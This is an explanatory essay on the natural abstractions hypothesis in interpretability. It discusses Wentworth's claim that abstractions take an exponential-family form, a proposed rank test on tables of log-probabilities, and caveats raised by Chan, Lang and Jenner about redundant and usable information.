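Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a neural network represents. Wentworth argues that they also need to know what kinds of structure in the world it could represent. With a sound version of his claim, they would know to look for a few sums of local terms whose multipliers change between situations. In a comment under *Maxent and Abstractions*, he says that the main immediate gain would be easier calculation when finding and using abstractions.

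It would also suggest a test that doesn't require anyone to know the statistics beforehand. The claimed form implies

$$\log p(x\mid h)-\log m(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\lambda_k(h)F_k(x)-\log Z(h),$$

where $F_k$ is the $k$-th local sum. Put these numbers in a table with a row for each value of $h$ and a column for each state. The table has rank at most $D+1$, for the same reason that a softmax layer's width limits its table of log-probabilities. In a small simulated system, a researcher could measure the rank as more values of $h$ are added. If it kept rising, no short list of statistics would be enough.

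A low rank would not identify the statistics uniquely, because other combinations of them define the same family of distributions. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the existing theorems don't divide the redundant information into separate concepts. Researchers would have to test experimentally whether a network has separate directions for a gear's speed and temperature.

They would also have to measure whether the network represents the information in a usable way. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but someone with only the output can't use that information. Two networks could therefore contain the same information about the gear while only one could output its speed.

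The exponential form also wouldn't show that different networks use the same summaries. *Natural Abstraction* proposes another definition, based on preferences over information, and gives cases in which strong natural abstractions exist at some levels of capability but not at others. Comparing networks of several sizes would test this directly. Wentworth told AXRP that his framework can't yet handle mathematical abstractions such as groups, even though they seem natural, so some concepts would need a different theory.
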